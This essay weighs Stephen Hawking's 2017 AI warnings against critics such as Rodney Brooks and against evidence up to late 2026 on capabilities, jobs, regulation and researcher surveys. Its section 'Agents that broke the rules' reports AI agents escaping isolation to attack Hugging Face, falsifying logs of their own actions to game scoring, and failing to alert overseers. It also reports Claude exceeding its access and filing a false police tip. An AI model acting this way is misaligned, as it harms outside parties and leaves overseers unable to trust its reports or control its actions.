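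Brooks was least convincing about goals. He considered a standard thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into paper clips. He called this "just plain dumb", because a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. It probably would, but it could understand the harm without caring about it. Successful swindlers understand the harm they cause, and the engineers in Hawking's dam example know that ants will drown but build the dam anyway.

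Brooks wrote that long before machines that want to get rid of us, there would be less intelligent belligerent ones, and before those "the really grumpy machines". He expected people to adjust the technology and their surroundings along the way. This reasonably describes how societies usually adapt to new technology, but it assumes that progress is gradual and that early machines show their faults. Hawking feared an AI that improves itself too fast for people to make those adjustments.

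Brooks also objected that such warnings cannot be proved wrong. He argued that Isaac Newton, if shown an iPhone, would not have known its limits and might have guessed that it could turn lead into gold. People who imagine a far-off superintelligence are in the same position, he said, and can give it any power they like. When he raised doubts, they told him that he didn't understand how powerful it would be, and he answered, "That is not an argument." He was right, and Hawking's claim that machines might surpass us by more than we surpass snails is open to the same complaint, though not knowing a machine's limits is no reason to assume that they are low.

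Despite his scorn, Brooks agreed with Hawking that human-level AI is possible in principle, and said he would never have gone into the field otherwise. He also thought people were probably underestimating AI's long-term effects. He disagreed with Hawking mainly about timing, which matters to Hawking's advice to prepare because preparation can start too early to be of much use.

### Other researchers that year

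John Giannandrea, Google's head of search and AI, complained in September 2017 about AI hype in general. Huddleston (2017), in *Google's AI Chief Is 'Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse'*, reported his remarks in the context of a public quarrel between Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. Giannandrea called the leap to superhuman intelligence and its ethical problems "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible", and said that AI systems were not nearly as general-purpose as a four-year-old child. Like much of what Brooks wrote, that comparison describes the systems of 2017, while the last danger Hawking named concerned later ones.

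Subbarao Kambhampati was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the society whose panel on long-term AI futures Hawking mentioned in Lisbon. In Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*, he called Musk needlessly alarmist and his takeover scenarios far-fetched. He cited a 2016 Obama administration report that left out superintelligence, but that omission is weak evidence about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Kambhampati accepted that a few people might reasonably think about these worries, but he objected to Musk's "megaphone", which he thought was distorting the public debate.

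François Chollet, a deep learning researcher at Google, replied to Musk in a tweet on 16 July 2017, according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that AI makes a few existing threats worse and that it was "unclear that it creates any new ones". Hawking could have accepted most of this, since war, oppression and unemployment are old threats and only an AI with a will of its own is new. But an old threat can get much worse, as war did when nuclear weapons arrived in 1945.

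### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Kambhampati's complaint about the megaphone is part of a wider objection that fear of a distant catastrophe takes attention away from harms AI is already causing or soon will. Several people raised this objection to Musk's warnings in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called Musk's obsession a distraction from AI's impact on jobs and weapons. Martin Ford, who writes about automation, thought Musk's fears were legitimate but probably at least 30 to 50 years early, and wanted people to concentrate on unemployment, privacy and cyberwarfare.

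This objection fits Hawking less well than Musk, because in Lisbon Hawking named both of Etzioni's concerns before he mentioned AI that might destroy us. Newspapers could still report the destruction and leave out the jobs. People continued to raise the objection after Hawking's death. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

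Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

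The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and well within chance. Participants in that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

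These results count against the simplest form of the objection, that a frightening headline displaces a reader's other worries. They don't show what years of such headlines would do, or whether a warning from someone as famous as Hawking would have a stronger effect. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk as high without having to choose between them, whereas a parliament has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Etzioni and Kambhampati were complaining about public debate and policy, so the part of their objection that mattered most to them is still untested.

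## The points in dispute and the evidence since 2017

Hawking and his critics disagreed mostly about the future. Nine years have since passed, which is long enough to check some of the forecasts they relied on but too short to test a warning about the whole of civilisation.

### How near is human-level AI?

Brooks thought human-level AI was so far off that worrying about it in 2017 was premature, while Hawking wanted people to start preparing even if it was decades away.

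On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had verified every step. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

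Claude had human help. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI's results from October are better evidence of what a model can do with little help. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had produced solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that the three withdrawals were due to a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

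Brooks has scored his own forecasts every year since January 2018. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that they "held up pretty well" and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. He had said that no robot would find its way around a cluttered home with steps, even in a laboratory, before 2026, and none had. He had hoped that someone would demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door by about 2025, but nobody had. He still expects no AI with the ongoing existence of a mouse before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. In an update that summer, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he marked two more robot forecasts as correct 18 months early because he saw no real progress towards either.

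Brooks also predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published papers about it. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, fit that prediction well, though he admits he had no idea it would be them.

Brooks's good record is compatible with the Riemann proof because hardly any of his 2018 forecasts about AI concerned work that a machine can do entirely on a computer, and none concerned mathematics. Most were about robots' hands, legs and ability to cope with an unfamiliar house. A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" is also correct if the event never happens, so a run of correct forecasts shows that Brooks was right to doubt the hype, but not that he could have foreseen a sudden advance.

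Brooks's distinction between performance and competence still partly applies here. He complains that a language model gives something that sounds like an answer, and in most work a person then has to check whether it is one. Lean rejects a proof that only sounds right, so a model can make thousands of bad attempts without a person having to check each one, but few jobs have such a checker. But the Go program that Brooks used as his example in 2017 could only play Go, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write code and letters.

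A harder test would be to give an AI a year of open-ended work that can't be graded automatically, such as running a small company, and compare its results and costs with those of people. Until an AI passes such a test, human-level ability at everything remains a forecast. But an AI doesn't need human physical skills to do harm over the internet, and the case for delaying preparation is much weaker than in 2017.

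### Agents that broke the rules

Hawking feared an AI whose will conflicts with ours. Brooks expected mildly troublesome machines to appear long before dangerous ones, which would give people time to adjust. The best evidence on both points comes from AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

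Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. METR found that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, not stealing answers. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to check those records. OpenAI had apparently not set up any such check. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale.

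The agents' written reasoning shows many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so "We should continue." According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One chose not to delete anything because of "huge ethical risks" but kept using the access it had gained.

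These findings have limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they say such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder incidents, in which Claude got into a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. In one, reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in a police tip form.

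So AI can act against its makers' wishes. Whether it has a "will of its own" is a separate question. OpenAI had told its agents to pass a test, and they kept trying after the permitted ways had run out. A machine with a will of its own would pursue an aim that nobody gave it, from one task to the next, even when doing so didn't improve its score. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which fits less neatly with just trying to pass the test. But some of these already expected to be disqualified, so they had little to lose.

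The distinction may not matter much to the victim, Hugging Face, which was in roughly the position of the ants in Hawking's dam example. The incidents also support Brooks's argument, since troublesome machines did come before catastrophic ones. But METR mentions earlier incidents during training, and whatever OpenAI learned from them did not prevent the attack in July.

Researchers could test whether AI agents have a will of their own by giving them long and varied work in which misbehaviour never improves the score, and checking whether the same unwanted aim keeps turning up. An agent that resisted being switched off after finishing its task would be especially worrying, because one that was merely overzealous about the task would have no reason to resist.

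### Jobs

Hawking warned that machines might quickly destroy millions of jobs, and Adler answered that disruption always creates more jobs than it removes. The American figures for 2026 partly support both claims.

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment and found that the United States now has about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million the trend predicts. White-collar jobs have fallen by roughly 700,000 since April 2023, while other jobs have grown by 4.4 million, for a total gain of about 3.7 million.

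Most of the missing workers were never hired, rather than losing jobs they already had. This loss is less visible than the one Hawking described, and it affects people who are just starting out. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

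It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The researchers themselves also point to higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. The timing adds to the doubt, because the decline began in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few employers had reorganised work around it. The count of missing jobs also assumes that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old rate without AI, and nobody knows whether it would have.

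Call centres are a better place to look, because chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. But The Straits Times (2026) reports in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* that Philippine contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association. The global decline of about 2% a year is not swift, and its timing is weak evidence that chatbots caused it.

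Economists could get a firmer answer by following similar firms that adopted AI at different times and counting everyone who gained or lost work, including at competing firms. Testing Adler's claim about the long run would require decades of such data. So far, Hawking's forecast of swift destruction has not come true, and Adler cannot credit AI with the 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere.

### Regulation

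Krzanich asked in Lisbon what anyone would regulate about AI. Legislators took years to answer. They mostly regulate what companies must do and disclose, and leave the design of AI systems to their developers.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In stages from February 2025 | Bans some uses; developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
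| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the duties under the two state laws. The European law is broader but keeps being delayed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also bans apps that make fake nude images of people from 2 December 2026.

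The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

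Krzanich was right that detailed rules written in 2017 would probably have aimed at the wrong thing. Parliaments could have required companies to report accidents, as they already required of airlines, but they would have had trouble specifying which companies and which accidents. The European Parliament's resolution of that year was about robots and suggested a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced ones, which would do nothing about a language model. Even the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, barely dealt with general-purpose models, and legislators added most of the rules for them after ChatGPT appeared.

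He was less right to treat this as a reason to wait. More than seven years passed between the Parliament's resolution and the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024, and its main rules for high-risk systems are still a year away. If legislators start only when the danger is clear, they will finish long afterwards. The new reporting duties offer a partial test of whether stricter laws would have helped in 2017. If they reveal incidents that companies would otherwise have kept quiet, and developers then change what they do, such simple duties would probably have been worth having earlier.

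### What AI researchers think

In July 2017 Brooks said that the people giving these warnings did not work in AI. Two months earlier, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had published a survey of people who did, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016 they had written to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied, about a fifth of those contacted.

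The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues report that the researchers gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. They also asked the researchers to assume that such machines would exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". The median answer for extremely bad was 5%. Since extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome, the category is closer to Hawking's "worst" than to his earlier "last".

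AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | About 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

The last of these is the survey described in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports another survey, from late 2019, which recontacted some of the original respondents and asked about machines that could do "every or almost every task". It also produced a date of about 2060. So the expected date hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, the year ChatGPT became famous. The median estimate of the chance of disaster did not change.

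The dates are not very reliable. AI Impacts also asked about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the two dates should be nearly the same. But the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines that can do every task. The 2016 respondents also expected AI to write a high-school essay by about 2026, but pupils were using ChatGPT to do their homework within weeks of its release in November 2022.

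Wording affects the risk figures as well. In 2023 some respondents were asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control the AI. Their median was 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more likely. The figures show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but little more precise than that. Only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

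The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a more recent survey, conducted in April and May 2026, with a different mix of respondents, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. Both the experts and the forecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the summer of 2025. The survey's question about AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years is too different from Grace's for the results to be added to the table.

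In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list shows that the worry is not limited to outsiders, but it doesn't show what proportion of the field agrees, because people chose whether to sign.

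The third winner of that award, Yann LeCun, did not sign, and told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. Brooks also remains unconvinced, and wrote in January 2026 that the current hype was the craziest he had seen in fifty years. AI researchers as a group therefore neither reject nor endorse Hawking's warning. The typical respondent thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, but puts the chance of catastrophe at about one in twenty.

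### Medicine and weapons

Hawking hoped that AI would help to eradicate disease. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a study in which an AI system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Both differences are large, but the second is more useful because most patients don't have such rare diseases. However, a hospital would send the hardest cases to specialists, and real patients sometimes forget symptoms or skip tests, which the simulated patients didn't do. The study measured diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether patients would live longer.

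Autonomous weapons came first on Hawking's list of dangers, and they are now the subject of a lawsuit. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one on 25 September 2026. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, although a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The case shows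 a government treating a developer's attempt to stop its model from choosing human targets as a reason to distrust the developer, though it doesn't show that Claude has chosen any.
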